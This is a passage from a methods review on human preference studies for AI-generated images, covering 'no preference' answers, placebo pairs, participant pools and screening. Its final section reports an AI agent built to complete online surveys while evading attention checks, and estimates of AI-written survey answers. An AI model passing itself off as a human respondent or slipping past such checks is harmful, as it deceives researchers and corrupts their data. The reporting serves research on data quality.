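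All of this comes from a task with a right answer, so it may not apply to questions of taste. Jenadeleh and colleagues cite two studies from outside image research. In a study of hearing aids, participants answered more consistently on repeated testing when they could decline to choose. In a small experiment on hearing faint tones, the option to decline made measurement slightly more efficient.

### The case for forced choice

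The main argument for forced choice is that people can respond to differences they aren't aware of. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested this with adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly to make image-recognition software misidentify them. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette. The researchers had altered one version so that software would label it a cat, and the other so that software would label it something else, such as a truck. Participants had unlimited time to answer "Which image looks more cat-like?", with no third answer available.

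The weakest alteration changed no pixel by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Participants still chose the version altered towards the cat, or whichever object the question named, 52 percent of the time, a small but statistically reliable difference from the 50 percent expected by chance. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), a Google DeepMind article about the research, reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. Many would presumably have pressed "not sure" if they could, and the effect might then have been too small to detect. The study doesn't prove this, since nobody had that option.

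The experiment had 389 participants, who each answered 96 real questions. A share of 52 percent becomes statistically significant only at about 2,400 independent answers, so a small watermark study would probably fail to detect it. The alterations were also designed to suggest a particular object, which the question named, whereas a watermark isn't designed to suggest anything. The result therefore shows that forced choice can register unnoticed differences, but not that watermarks produce them.

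*Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (Gur, Rubin and colleagues, 1997) compared forced choice with a five-category scale that had a middle answer. Three radiologists viewed 140 pairs of chest X-rays, each made up of a digitised original and a version compressed about 60 to 1. They judged which image was better for deciding whether specific abnormalities were present. On the scale, they chose the middle answer, "comparable" or "equivalent for diagnosis", 88.5 percent of the time. When they had to pick one image, they picked the uncompressed one 66.8 percent of the time.

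Gur and colleagues correctly concluded that the scale was significantly worse at detecting small differences, but the two results don't contradict each other. A radiologist may see that one image is crisper and still judge, correctly, that both would lead to the same diagnosis. Forced choice revealed a visible difference, and the scale recorded the opinion that it was unimportant. A developer could not honestly claim from the 88.5 percent alone that the compression was invisible, and reporting only the 66.8 percent would exaggerate how much it mattered.

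### A skip button is a third answer

Some studies offer only two answers but let participants skip a pair. *Users prefer Guetzli JPEG over same-sized libjpeg* (Alakuijala, Obryk and colleagues, 2017) used this design to compare Guetzli, Google's new program for making JPEG files, with the standard program, libjpeg. Twenty-three participants compared versions of 31 photographs. The original stayed on the left of the screen while the two compressed versions alternated on the right, and participants clicked on the worst flaw in the version they liked less. They could skip a photograph if they saw no difference.

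Guetzli's version won 75 percent of the 614 answers collected. If all 23 participants had judged all 31 photographs, there would have been 713 answers, but they skipped 99, or 14 percent. Of all 713 possible answers, Guetzli's version won about 65 percent and the standard program's about 21 percent.

The preference for Guetzli is so strong that the skips don't change the conclusion, but in a closer contest they could. Suppose participants in a watermark study skip 70 percent of the pairs and favour the original in 60 percent of the rest. "60 percent preferred the original" is then true only of the pairs they didn't skip. Over all pairs, 18 percent of answers favour the original, 12 percent favour the watermarked version, and 70 percent favour neither.

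Skipping also gives people who see few differences less influence on the result. One Guetzli participant answered for only 11 of the 31 photographs, while others answered for all of them. Discarding photographs that people often skip can also raise the measured preference. When Alakuijala and colleagues left out the quarter of photographs with the fewest answers, the median preference across photographs rose to 80 percent. They had thought of this analysis only after collecting the data, so they kept 75 percent as their result. They were right to do so, because a photograph on which people see no difference is also evidence about the two programs.

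### Matching the format to the claim

To claim that people can't detect a change, a developer should use forced choice, ask which image has been altered, and collect enough answers to detect a small departure from an even split. A third answer would make this claim too easy to support, because people with only a faint impression would choose it.

A three-way choice with "no preference" is better for showing that people don't mind a change, because those who don't mind would pick that answer. It usually suits safety guidance and concept erasure, where the two pictures visibly differ and a forced choice would make people invent a preference between, for example, a swimsuit and a dress. If the intervention might spoil the images, "both good" and "both bad" should replace "no preference".

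A study that needs to support both claims can ask two questions. Flint (2012), in *Determining optimal medical image compression*, had ten physicians pick the lower-quality image in each pair, guessing if necessary, and then say whether they had guessed. The first answer works as a forced choice, and the second shows how many people felt unsure. Studies should report the two separately, because combining guesses and wrong answers into one percentage, as Flint did, hides the most interesting group, the people who thought they were guessing but were right more often than chance. The extra question lengthens the session, but it is probably worth the time for watermarks.

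Whichever format a developer chooses, they should use it in every study whose results will be compared. The report should give the exact wording of every answer option and state whether participants could skip a pair.

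## Interpreting a no-preference answer

Participants answer "no preference" for at least five reasons, some of them unfavorable to the developer. A 60 percent rate in a watermark study therefore doesn't show that people couldn't see the watermark 60 percent of the time. A low rate is no easier to interpret, because many people state a preference even between two identical things.

### Five reasons for the same answer

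A participant may have no preference because they see no difference between the images. This is the best possible result for a watermark, but it holds only for that person, on that screen, in the few seconds they spent looking. To check whether participants can see the watermark, researchers can show them the same pairs again and require them to choose which image contains it. If people are right more than half the time on pairs where they had no preference, some of them can see the watermark.

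Other participants see a difference but don't care about it. For them, the intervention changed the picture visibly but harmlessly, at least for the use they had in mind. Asking "Did you notice any difference?" after each no-preference answer separates these people from those who saw no difference, but many studies don't ask. In *Fidelity-preserving Learning-Based Image Compression* (2024), participants saw an original photograph between two compressed versions and chose the version closer to it. People who couldn't detect a difference and people who had no preference used the same button, "No preference between A and B". That is adequate for ranking compression methods, but we can't tell from the number of no-preference answers how often the versions looked the same.

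People making a general comparison may also not notice that an image lacks something they would need for a particular job. In *Influence of study design on digital pathology image quality evaluation* (Platiša, Van Brantegem and colleagues, 2017), six veterinary pathologists compared microscope images of animal tissue. They typically had no preference between an original and its JPEG-compressed version, and rated the two nearly the same. But when they searched for signs of viral infection, they did significantly worse on the compressed images. The search used only twelve images per version, so the result may not hold for other images.

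A participant may also answer "no preference" because each image is better in some respect. For example, safety guidance might improve the light in a portrait but spoil the hands. If the participant decides that these changes balance out, the answer won't record the damage to the hands. Separate questions about each quality, like the four in *Alchemist*, would reveal the trade-off, because this participant would choose the safer model's portrait for its appeal and the unmodified model's for its lack of defects.

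When both images are bad, a no-preference answer provides almost no evidence about the intervention, because it can hardly make an already bad image worse. The "both good" and "both bad" options identify such pairs only if researchers report the two separately. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a watermark for AI-written text, offered "both equally good" and "both equally bad" but merged them into one category of ties. It also recorded a tie when one annotator preferred the first text, another the second and a third neither, so some of its ties may be disagreements.

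The choice of prompts affects how often both images succeed. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Between 30 and 40 percent of the votes were draws. Draws were 37 percent more likely for questions that a language model rated very easy, and 35 percent more likely for those it rated highly objective. The gap between the two models' overall ratings made little difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that closely matched models tie more often. These findings seem to conflict, but the two analyses measured closeness differently, and both effects may be real. If the finding about easy questions also holds for images, a developer could raise the no-preference rate just by adding easy prompts such as "a red apple on a white table".

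The remaining possibility is that the participant didn't look, in which case the answer is missing data. Written comments can reveal this. *Comparison of Consumer Panels in Paired Preference Test. II* describes a toothpaste test in which 26.1 percent of a national panel and 20.8 percent of a local one stated no preference. The response sheets showed that the adults who gave this answer had found no difference, whereas the children had given no information.

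Careless participants don't always choose "no preference". *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) examined 52,043 comparisons of image quality by 342 people. The unreliable participants were mostly those who clicked one side nearly every time. In the example the paper examines closely, they always clicked left because the website had selected the left button by default. If "no preference" were the default, the same carelessness would make an intervention look harmless. A safety study should have no default answer, and it should include some pairs with an obvious difference to catch people who aren't looking.

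Even attentive people who see the same thing may answer differently, because they disagree about how large a difference must be to justify a preference. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), judges agreed a little about which item was better and hardly at all about when to call a tie. The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which has the same reference points as Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa was about 0.25 when the researchers merged ties with one of the two preferences, but 0.07 when they merged the two preferences, leaving only the distinction between a tie and a preference.

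### False preferences in food tests

Food researchers have studied the opposite problem in most depth, especially at the University of California, Davis, and Ewha Womans University in Seoul. They give people two samples of the same product, called a placebo pair, and ask which they prefer. Choosing either sample counts as a false preference.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, ran a series of such tests with more than 2,000 consumers. When people tasted two identical potato chip samples and were given a single no-preference option, about 30 percent chose it and about 70 percent reported a preference. Placing the option at the top, middle or bottom of the answer sheet made no significant difference. Earlier research with cigarettes had found that 40 percent chose each item and 20 percent chose neither, but Jeon and colleagues didn't always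 see that pattern. Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans did.

In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) tested chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies, and also found that most participants stated false preferences. The researchers also had people score how much they liked each sample, and counted two equal scores as no preference. This produced slightly fewer false preferences than asking for a preference directly. A six-point scale produced the fewest, which Kim and colleagues attribute simply to its having fewer categories. Two scores are more likely to be equal when there are fewer to choose from.

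*Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (Lam, King and colleagues, 2015) compared three test designs for Compusense, a consumer taste-testing company. The abstract gives preliminary results for 100 consumers, and the later poster by Lam and colleagues gives results for 90. Participants tasted fruit drinks with 7 or 8 percent sugar and chips with more or less salt, and each design also included identical samples. Fewer than 30 percent chose "no preference" in every design. That figure isn't a pure placebo rate, because the tests included samples that really differed. Both people who could tell the samples apart and people who couldn't chose "no preference", which is direct evidence that the answer has more than one meaning. Even people who answered consistently within one design often changed their preference in another.

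### Why people prefer one of two identical things

The question itself is the most likely cause of false preferences. People who receive two samples in a preference test will reasonably assume that the samples differ, and may feel that answering "no preference" is a failure to do the job. Kim and colleagues call this the hidden demand characteristics of the test. *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues, 2014) provides the best evidence for this explanation. Excluding people who state a false preference often leaves 20 to 35 percent of the original participants. When Xia and colleagues used unusual instructions and questions designed to reverse the demand, 80 to 90 percent remained. If most false preferences came from the taste of the samples, changing the instructions should not have removed so many of them.

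A safety study shouldn't simply copy those instructions. Wording that makes "no preference" the expected answer might also discourage people from reporting a slight dislike of the intervention, which would bias the results in the developer's favour.

Position can also affect people's choices without their knowing it. *Stranger than Fiction* recounts an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They systematically preferred the pair furthest to the right, but when asked why, they gave reasons other than position. A participant's explanation is therefore weak evidence that a preference between two images is real.

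The number of options matters too. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three different no-preference answers, the share choosing any of them rose to as much as 60 percent. Someone picking at random would choose "no preference" 33 percent of the time if it were one option in three, and 60 percent of the time if three of five options expressed it. The observed rates are close to these figures, which suggests that part of a no-preference rate comes from how many of the options express no preference. This doesn't prove that people chose at random, and random choice wouldn't explain the difference between Koreans and Americans.

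### What happens with identical images

There are good reasons to expect fewer false preferences with images than with food. Food researchers call their samples "putatively identical" because two chips from the same bag may differ in salt or crunch, whereas two copies of an image file are identical. A taster also has to compare one sample with the memory of another, while a viewer can look back and forth between images. But online participants often work quickly for small payments, and they may worry that too many no-preference answers will look lazy.

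The few image studies with identical pairs suggest that false preferences are less common than with food but still occur. Platiša and colleagues mixed 18 identical pairs into the 63 that each pathologist judged. The pathologists rated their preference from −3 (left) to +3 (right), with 0 for no preference. For identical copies of the original, at least the middle half of the answers were 0. For identical copies of a blurred version, roughly a quarter of the answers favoured the left copy and a quarter the right. Each version received only 18 answers. They came from six professionals who also had to rate the similarity of each pair, so ordinary users might report false preferences more often. Still, the difference between the original and the blurred version is a reason to include placebo pairs made from the safer model's images as well as from the unmodified model's.

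In a larger study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether two small image patches were the same, rather than which they preferred. The patches appeared one after the other, for a second each. Every worker judged 40 check pairs, of which 32 were identical and 8 obviously different. Workers answered "same" for 70.4 percent of the check pairs. Even if they never made a mistake on the different pairs, they must have called at least 12 percent of the identical ones different, although their training had led them to expect that about 40 percent of pairs would be identical.

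Reviewers for *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025) chose the astronomical image most similar to a reference, and some rows of images included a copy of the reference. A few reviewers missed the copy, usually choosing another very similar image instead. Reviewers also slightly favoured images placed closer to the reference on the page. In the study by Testolina and colleagues, position also influenced the unreliable participants when the pictures were identical.

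None of these studies measured how often ordinary users state a preference between two identical AI-generated images when they can answer "no preference", and there seem to be no published figures. A developer who needs this placebo rate therefore has to measure it.

### Using a placebo rate as a baseline

The identicality norm is the pattern of answers that people give when comparing identical items. For the chips in Jeon and colleagues' experiments, it was about 35 percent for each sample and 30 percent for neither, assuming that the false preferences split evenly. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) explains that the norm can depend on the type of product, and that comparing real answers with it can reveal groups of consumers with different tastes.

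Christensen and colleagues also warn against treating the norm as exact. A statistical test that earlier researchers proposed did this, and Christensen and colleagues found that it produces too many false findings unless the norm comes from a very large sample, because random error in the measured norm is treated as an effect of the product.

The size of the problem is easy to estimate. Suppose the real pairs are in fact no different from the placebo pairs, and a study has n answers for real pairs and m for placebo pairs. Treating the placebo percentages as exact makes the chi-square statistic, a measure of how far the real answers depart from the expected ones, about 1 + n/m times too large on average. With three possible answers and the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of a false finding is then approximately

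0.05^(1/(1 + n/m))

| Answers for real pairs | Answers for placebo pairs | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50 | about 70% |
| 400 | 400 | about 22% |
| 400 | 4,000 | about 7% |

It is better to collect answers to placebo pairs and real pairs in the same study, and to compare them with a test that allows for random error in both. Christensen and colleagues identified two such tests that work well at ordinary sample sizes. Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015) estimate people's bias from both kinds of pairs together in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*. Using a published norm from another study would avoid collecting placebo answers, but even a huge sample doesn't make up for different participants, pictures or buttons.

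Researchers can also use placebo pairs to exclude people who state false preferences. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) note in *Paired Preference Tests* that this greatly reduces the sample, although fewer people fail when asked about buying instead of liking. For a safety study, it is usually better to keep everyone and use the placebo answers as a baseline, because exclusion leaves the people most willing to say "no preference". A developer who wants to show that quality hasn't fallen shouldn't select for that willingness.

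Combining the placebo and the real comparison in one set of three images can also bias the results. In *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020) gave 256 consumers sets of three orange juices that were hard to tell apart, two identical and one different. People tended to prefer the identical samples to the different one. In an image study, the same bias would look like dislike of the watermark if the set had two copies of the original and one watermarked version, and like approval if it had two watermarked copies and one original.

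### When opposed groups cancel out

A placebo rate can also reveal an effect that doesn't appear in net preference. Suppose a developer collects 400 answers for placebo pairs and 400 for real pairs, each with one image from the safer model and one from the unmodified model.

| Type of pair | One image | No preference | The other image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo (left / right) | 140 | 120 | 140 |
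| Real (with / without the intervention) | 160 | 80 | 160 |

Net preference for the real pairs is zero, since 160 people chose each image. A report that gave only this figure would find no loss of quality. But the no-preference rate is 20 percent for the real pairs and 30 percent for the placebo pairs. To test whether chance could explain the difference, add the two rows together, which gives 300, 200 and 300. If the type of pair made no difference, each row should contain about half of these totals: 150, 100 and 150. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

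χ² = 4 × (10²/150) + 2 × (20²/100) ≈ 10.7

The table has two rows and three columns, so the test has two degrees of freedom, meaning that two of the counts in a row can vary once the row's total is fixed. The p-value is about 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation. People see a difference between the images but disagree about which they prefer.

To estimate how many people that might involve, suppose some participants respond to the difference and always choose an image, while the rest answer as they would for a placebo pair. For the no-preference rate to fall from 30 to 20 percent, a third of the answers must come from people who respond to the difference. Half of these answers, or one in six overall, would then favour the unmodified model's image, so a claim that nothing was lost would leave out a large group.

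The test doesn't show why participants' answers differ. Some participants may consistently dislike the intervention while others like it, or everyone may prefer it in landscapes and dislike it in portraits. Participants may also have no real preference but feel obliged to choose when they see any difference. Breaking the results down by type of picture would reveal the second pattern. To check whether individuals' preferences are stable, researchers can show each person several pairs and repeat some of them later with the sides swapped. Unstable answers on the repeated pairs would suggest that people felt obliged to choose. The inconsistency that Lam and colleagues found makes these repeats worthwhile.

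The calculation assumes 800 independent answers. If the same people judged both kinds of pairs, as they should, the analysis must account for this, for example by resampling whole participants as *ScoreDial* did. If participants favour one side of the screen, the placebo counts for left and right will differ even though the images don't. When the images in the real pairs are randomly assigned to sides, the correct baseline for each image is the average of the two placebo counts.

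A no-preference rate can be interpreted only by comparing it with a placebo rate from the same people, task and interface. If 60 percent of answers are "no preference" for both real and placebo pairs, the study has found no sign that people respond to the intervention. If the placebo rate is 90 percent, a 60 percent rate for real pairs shows that many people do respond. The placebo pairs should appear unannounced among the real ones, with the same question, buttons and image size, and there should be enough of them to estimate their rate about as precisely as the rate for real pairs.

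## Choosing and screening participants

A preference study shows only how people similar to its participants respond. For example, a photo retoucher may immediately notice a faint grid in the sky that everyone scrolling on a phone misses. Researchers who study generated images mostly recruit crowd workers, domain experts, volunteers from their own institution, or the developers themselves.

### The four pools

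Crowd workers do short online tasks for pay through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Of the four pools, they are the most like a product's ordinary users, though users have no financial reason to hurry. They tend to notice whatever stands out at a glance, such as colour, style or a badly drawn face. They are also cheap. Otani and colleagues paid 5 cents per rating task, or about $10 an hour, and collected 15,000 ratings in 30 hours for about $750 before platform fees. However, a study may find no difference between images because many of the workers didn't look carefully.

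Domain experts, such as artists, photographers, designers and radiologists, stand in for demanding customers and find flaws that most people miss, but they cost much more. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) paid ten professional designers about $90 an hour, or about 60 cents per comparison, to compare posters, logos and other designs from four image generators.

Experts can mislead a developer who assumes everyone shares their taste. The designers in *TASTE* agreed only weakly about which designs were better (alpha was about 0.19). One designer flagged 3 percent of images as having content unrelated to the prompt, while another flagged 26 percent. Experts also struggle to predict what a particular user will like. In *PrefGen*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed ten experts images that a real user had liked and disliked, then asked which of two new images suited that user better.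 The experts were right 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Developers are the most sensitive judges of their own watermark because they know its pattern, which is why Gowal and colleagues had their own team inspect candidate watermarks. Developers don't represent any group of customers, except perhaps people trying to find and remove the watermark, and testing them takes only their working time. If they try hard and still can't pick out the watermarked image, few users will. But they usually want the watermark to pass, so they may not look very hard. Hiding which image is which doesn't remove that incentive, though rewarding each correct answer would help.

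Volunteers from the researchers' institution are often students or colleagues, so they are mostly young, educated people who know something about AI images. They cost little and tend to pay attention. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran an in-person pilot survey with 88 student volunteers, who didn't browse other websites during the survey, though online participants often did. But colleagues may guess which picture comes from the new method and want it to win. Volunteer groups are also usually small, so one person's habits can shift the result. *GenShield* (2026), for example, had 20 volunteers check corrected images for faults of structure, physics and texture.

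### Why expertise is specific

A finding that experts saw no difference is informative only if the report describes what the experts know. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) asked 13 prominent artists how they would recognise AI-generated pictures that had fooled other professional artists. In a supposed watercolour, they pointed to white painted over a dark area, which is impossible because watercolour is transparent. In a sketch, they noticed lines that neither pencil nor charcoal would make. A photo retoucher would probably check noise, edges and smooth gradients instead, and an engineer who knows a watermark's pattern would look for that pattern. Each kind of expert could miss signs that another would notice.

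Such knowledge can also go out of date. The 13 artists recognised 65 percent of the images from Adobe's Firefly, then a fairly new generator, while less specialised professional artists recognised 75 percent. *Organic or Diffused* suggests that the 13 had learned the typical mistakes of more popular generators. That is plausible, but chance could also explain the difference, because the percentages imply that the 13 artists judged only about 23 Firefly images.

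Experts may agree on some questions but not on others. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), two professional designers judged whether two images showed the same object, character, logo or space. Their agreement was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, which is used for pairs of raters. This question has a right answer, unlike the questions about taste in *TASTE*. In *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025), four experts agreed fairly well about how simple a text was (alpha was 0.60) but hardly at all about the quality of the images that went with it (0.01).

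Participants described as "experts" may have no special knowledge of the question they are asked. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) describes its two annotators as having domain expertise, meaning a master's degree or higher in computer science or a related field and experience of evaluating unsafe and fake images. That background suited the labelling they did, but it would not make them experts in print quality.

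Even relevant expertise doesn't always help people choose between images. In *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), professional artists and laypeople used an image generator to copy existing pictures and to make new ones that departed from them. The artists did slightly better at both tasks, but when participants chose among four versions of the result after each prompt, the two groups chose about equally well (p = 0.71). However, most of the versions were nearly identical, and the experiment measured success with a computed similarity score, which could easily miss the fine details that artists notice.

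### Comparing experts with a crowd

*PrefGen* presents a method that adapts generated images to one person's taste. Mo and colleagues showed participants images that a user had liked, then asked which of two new images better reflected that user's taste. Fifteen experts in visual design and aesthetics chose the new method's image more than 63 percent of the time against each of six other methods. Fifty Prolific participants then made 900 comparisons, about 150 for each of the other methods, and chose the new method's image between 78.7 and 97.3 percent of the time.

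Mo and colleagues conclude that the method's advantage holds across different groups of people, which is reasonable because both the experts and the crowd preferred it. They attribute the crowd's wider margins to quick judgements based on obvious cues, such as colour palettes. They didn't test this explanation, and they don't report whether both groups judged the same pairs. If they are right, experts would probably show the wider margin for a watermark, because it isn't obvious at a glance.

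*Organic or Diffused* supports that expectation. The researchers gave the same survey to 177 Prolific users, 3,803 professional artists who volunteered, and the 13 prominent artists. Each person saw 20 images from a shared collection and judged whether a human or an AI had made them. Excluding "not sure" answers, the Prolific users were right 59 percent of the time, the professional artists 75 percent, and the prominent artists 83 percent. The professional artists outperformed the Prolific users by about 19 points on cartoons (82 percent against 64) but by only about 9 on oil and acrylic paintings (66 against 57).

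The 13 artists also called 21 percent of the human works AI-generated, often because they had found real mistakes by the human artist. An expert who reports a flaw in a watermarked image may not have found the watermark, so experts need to inspect unmodified images too.

Written instructions may not be enough to make uninformed participants judge images as informed ones do. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two annotators applied the same criteria to 50 generated images of each artefact. Only one had run workshops with members of the communities concerned. They agreed on only 58 percent of images when judging whether a Kasavu saree, a traditional garment from Kerala in India, had inappropriately "heavy" embellishment. Random yes-or-no answers would agree on about 50 percent.

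One person's agreement with a crowd can also vary with the subject of the picture. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) compared the photorealism ratings of a single annotator, who had a Middle Eastern background, with those of a crowd. For images of Middle Eastern people, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.80. For images of South Asian people, the annotator's ratings averaged 2.48 on a three-point scale, while the crowd's averaged 1.27. A developer who checked a single judge against a crowd on only one subject might wrongly trust that judge on every subject.

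Different pools of raters agree better when they judge which generator is best overall. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), the raters' scores for the generators correlated at 0.87 with scores from the much larger public pool on the website ImgSys. This is weak evidence that one pool can replace another in a safety study, because generators differ from each other far more than an image differs from its watermarked copy.

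No published study seems to compare the no-preference rates of experts and a crowd on the same pairs. The closest evidence is again from *Organic or Diffused*, where ordinary users were the least confident in their answers and the 13 artists the most, so a crowd would probably choose "no preference" more often than experts in a watermark study. In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), 15 annotators with backgrounds including design, computer vision and media production could answer "tie". The researchers combined the answers by majority vote, so the results don't show whether the designers saw differences that the others missed.

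### Screening, step by step

Screening usually begins with a worker's record on the platform. Otani and colleagues tested several rules on MTurk, where requesters approve or reject each completed task. They used 100 generated images and 100 real photographs, each rated three times. The gap in the last column is the difference in realism ratings, which run from 1 to 5, between the photographs and the generated images.

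| Who could take part (adults only) | Agreement on realism (alpha) | Median time per task | Gap in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 99% approval over 5,000 tasks | 0.11 | 12 seconds | 0.97 |
| The same, in English-speaking countries | 0.39 | 16 seconds | 1.60 |
| The same, plus a short skill test | 0.37 | 20 seconds | 1.61 |
| Workers with MTurk's "Master" status | 0.53 | 25 seconds | 1.93 |

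The group that met only the approval rule worked fastest, agreed least and saw a gap half as large as the Masters did. A high approval rate shows that past requesters paid for the work, but many pay without checking it. In a safety study, such participants would make almost any intervention look less harmful than it is.

Researchers can also check participants' devices. In *Impact of feedback on crowdsourced visual quality assessment with paired comparisons* (2024), Jenadeleh, Heß and colleagues required a computer with a large enough screen and a particular browser, so that the images would appear at full size. Software can verify the window's size but usually can't detect whether the screen is dim or dirty.

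*Prominence-Aware Artifact Detection and Dataset for Image Super-Resolution* (2025) trained participants on four practice questions with explained answers, then tested them on four more without revealing the answers. Jenadeleh, Heß and colleagues used six practice pairs, two each with imperceptible, noticeable and very large differences. Training for a study with a no-preference option should likewise include an identical pair and an obviously different one, so that participants learn that every answer option is acceptable. If the claim is about ordinary users, training shouldn't show the intervention's typical flaws, because nobody will teach those users where to look.

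Trap pairs with an obvious answer, mixed into the main task, show which participants are still paying attention. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) paired images made for the prompt with images made for a different prompt. That trap suits a question about prompt match, but participants could pass it without looking at fine texture, so a watermark study needs traps in which one image has heavy visible damage.

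Researchers also need to decide how many mistakes to allow. The *Prominence-Aware* study included four control questions in every 20 and excluded anyone who missed one. Under that rule, a careful person who misclicked on 2 percent of control questions would have about a 33 percent chance of exclusion over 100 questions, 20 of them controls. Jenadeleh, Heß and colleagues allowed eight mistakes in 40 trap questions.

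A minimum response time can catch people who click without looking. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) describes a system that blocked anyone who answered in under a second and capped each person at 200 tasks a day. Jenadeleh, Heß and colleagues showed each pair for at most eight seconds. A maximum time keeps viewing conditions similar, but it is riskier than a minimum because it may stop a careful person from finding a subtle flaw. Professional artists in *Organic or Diffused* spent longer on the images than ordinary users did, so a short limit could remove much of the artists' advantage.

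Repeating pairs with the sides swapped tests whether preferences are stable, and it also catches people who always click the same side. It misses people who always click "no preference", because their answers are consistent.

### Why trap pairs aren't enough

A person who passes every trap pair was paying attention but may still be unable to see subtle flaws. Besides showing trap pairs, Jenadeleh, Heß and colleagues had each of 200 MTurk workers compare photographs with compressed copies graded at ten levels of damage, from almost imperceptible to about 2.5 just noticeable differences. They excluded 51 workers for failing too many traps or skipping too many questions. The remaining 149 had each answered at least 80 percent of the traps correctly, yet they identified the original in only 69 percent of the graded pairs. They were probably paying attention, but many of the graded differences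 were too small for most people to see.

A watermark developer can make a graded series by adding the same watermark at, for example, one, two, four and eight times its normal strength, and asking participants which image contains it. If participants are right 52, 60, 78 and 95 percent of the time, they can evidently see this kind of mark when it is strong enough, so the 52 percent score is good evidence that few of them can see it at normal strength. If they are right only 51 percent of the time at eight times the strength, the study provides almost no evidence about the normal watermark. Unlike a questionnaire, the series also tests participants' screens.

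For safety guidance or concept erasure, a developer needs images with flaws of known visibility. The *Prominence-Aware* study offers a way to measure this. Thirty people looked at each highlighted region and said whether it was distorted, and the region's score was the share who said yes. A useful series would include flaws that 20, 50 and 80 percent of people see, though people would find them less often without the highlighting. Trained annotators can help find the flaws. For *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026), three of 12 trained annotators examined each image in turn, to find every flaw rather than reach a consensus.

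Agreement between participants can't replace a graded series, because people who all miss the same flaw can still agree perfectly. In *CAS-IQA* (2025), for example, three graduate students in biomedical engineering began rating synthetic X-ray images of blood vessels only after their practice scores correlated above 0.7.

A crowd study should usually use the graded series to describe its participants rather than exclude them. Removing everyone with ordinary eyesight or an ordinary screen would leave a group that doesn't represent users. But a developer who claims that nobody can detect a watermark should recruit the most sensitive people available.

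### Bots and AI-generated answers

Passing standard attention checks no longer proves that a participant is human. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completed surveys and evaded the usual checks. Many current models would easily pass a trap pair with an obvious answer.

AI use in survey responses depends heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin ran the same short survey on Prolific and MTurk in summer 2025, with identical entry requirements, and flagged 8 percent of Prolific participants and 84 percent of MTurk participants for using AI to write answers. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested seven platforms in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. The share of respondents who failed at least one of five AI-detection tests ranged from 6 percent on Prolific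 to 41 percent on MTurk, compared with 2.4 percent among people who took the survey in person. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which covers 5,200 respondents, reports rates of 11 to 16 percent on MTurk and 1 percent or less everywhere else.

These estimates differ partly because they count different things. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who get AI help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate on a platform on their own. Xu and Malkin counted mostly the first group, whereas *AI Agent Prevalence* counted only automated respondents, most of which behaved more like older scripts than modern AI. Prolific funded that study and built its main detection tool, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*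 quotes Westwood's objection that outsiders can't verify the results. But Zhang and colleagues also place Prolific lowest and MTurk highest, so the ranking of those two is fairly secure. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but many published image studies relied on it.

On the better platforms, careless humans are probably a bigger problem than bots. *AI Agent Prevalence* reports that differences in human data quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI help. A researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* estimates that 5 to 10 percent of online data is junk, depending on the platform.

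Inattentive participants are a particular problem in an image study with a "no preference" button, because the answer that takes the least effort is also the one a developer hopes to see. Suppose attentive participants prefer the original image in 45 percent of answers and the watermarked one in 25 percent, with no preference in the other 30. The watermark's net preference is −20 points. If screening misses some participants who always click "no preference", and they make up 6 percent of the sample, net preference is about −19 points and the no-preference rate is 34 percent. If they make up 41 percent, net preference is −12 points and the no-preference rate is 59 percent. Placebo pairs would show that the 59 percent is inflated, since the placebo rate would rise too, but the measured net preference would still be −12 points instead of −20.

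Trap pairs catch a script that always clicks the same button, but not a person or an AI agent that answers the obvious pairs correctly and clicks "no preference" for everything else. A graded series helps catch such participants, because they also miss the moderate flaws that attentive people find. Timing is less useful. The participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer over the survey than the others, although the difference wasn't significant.

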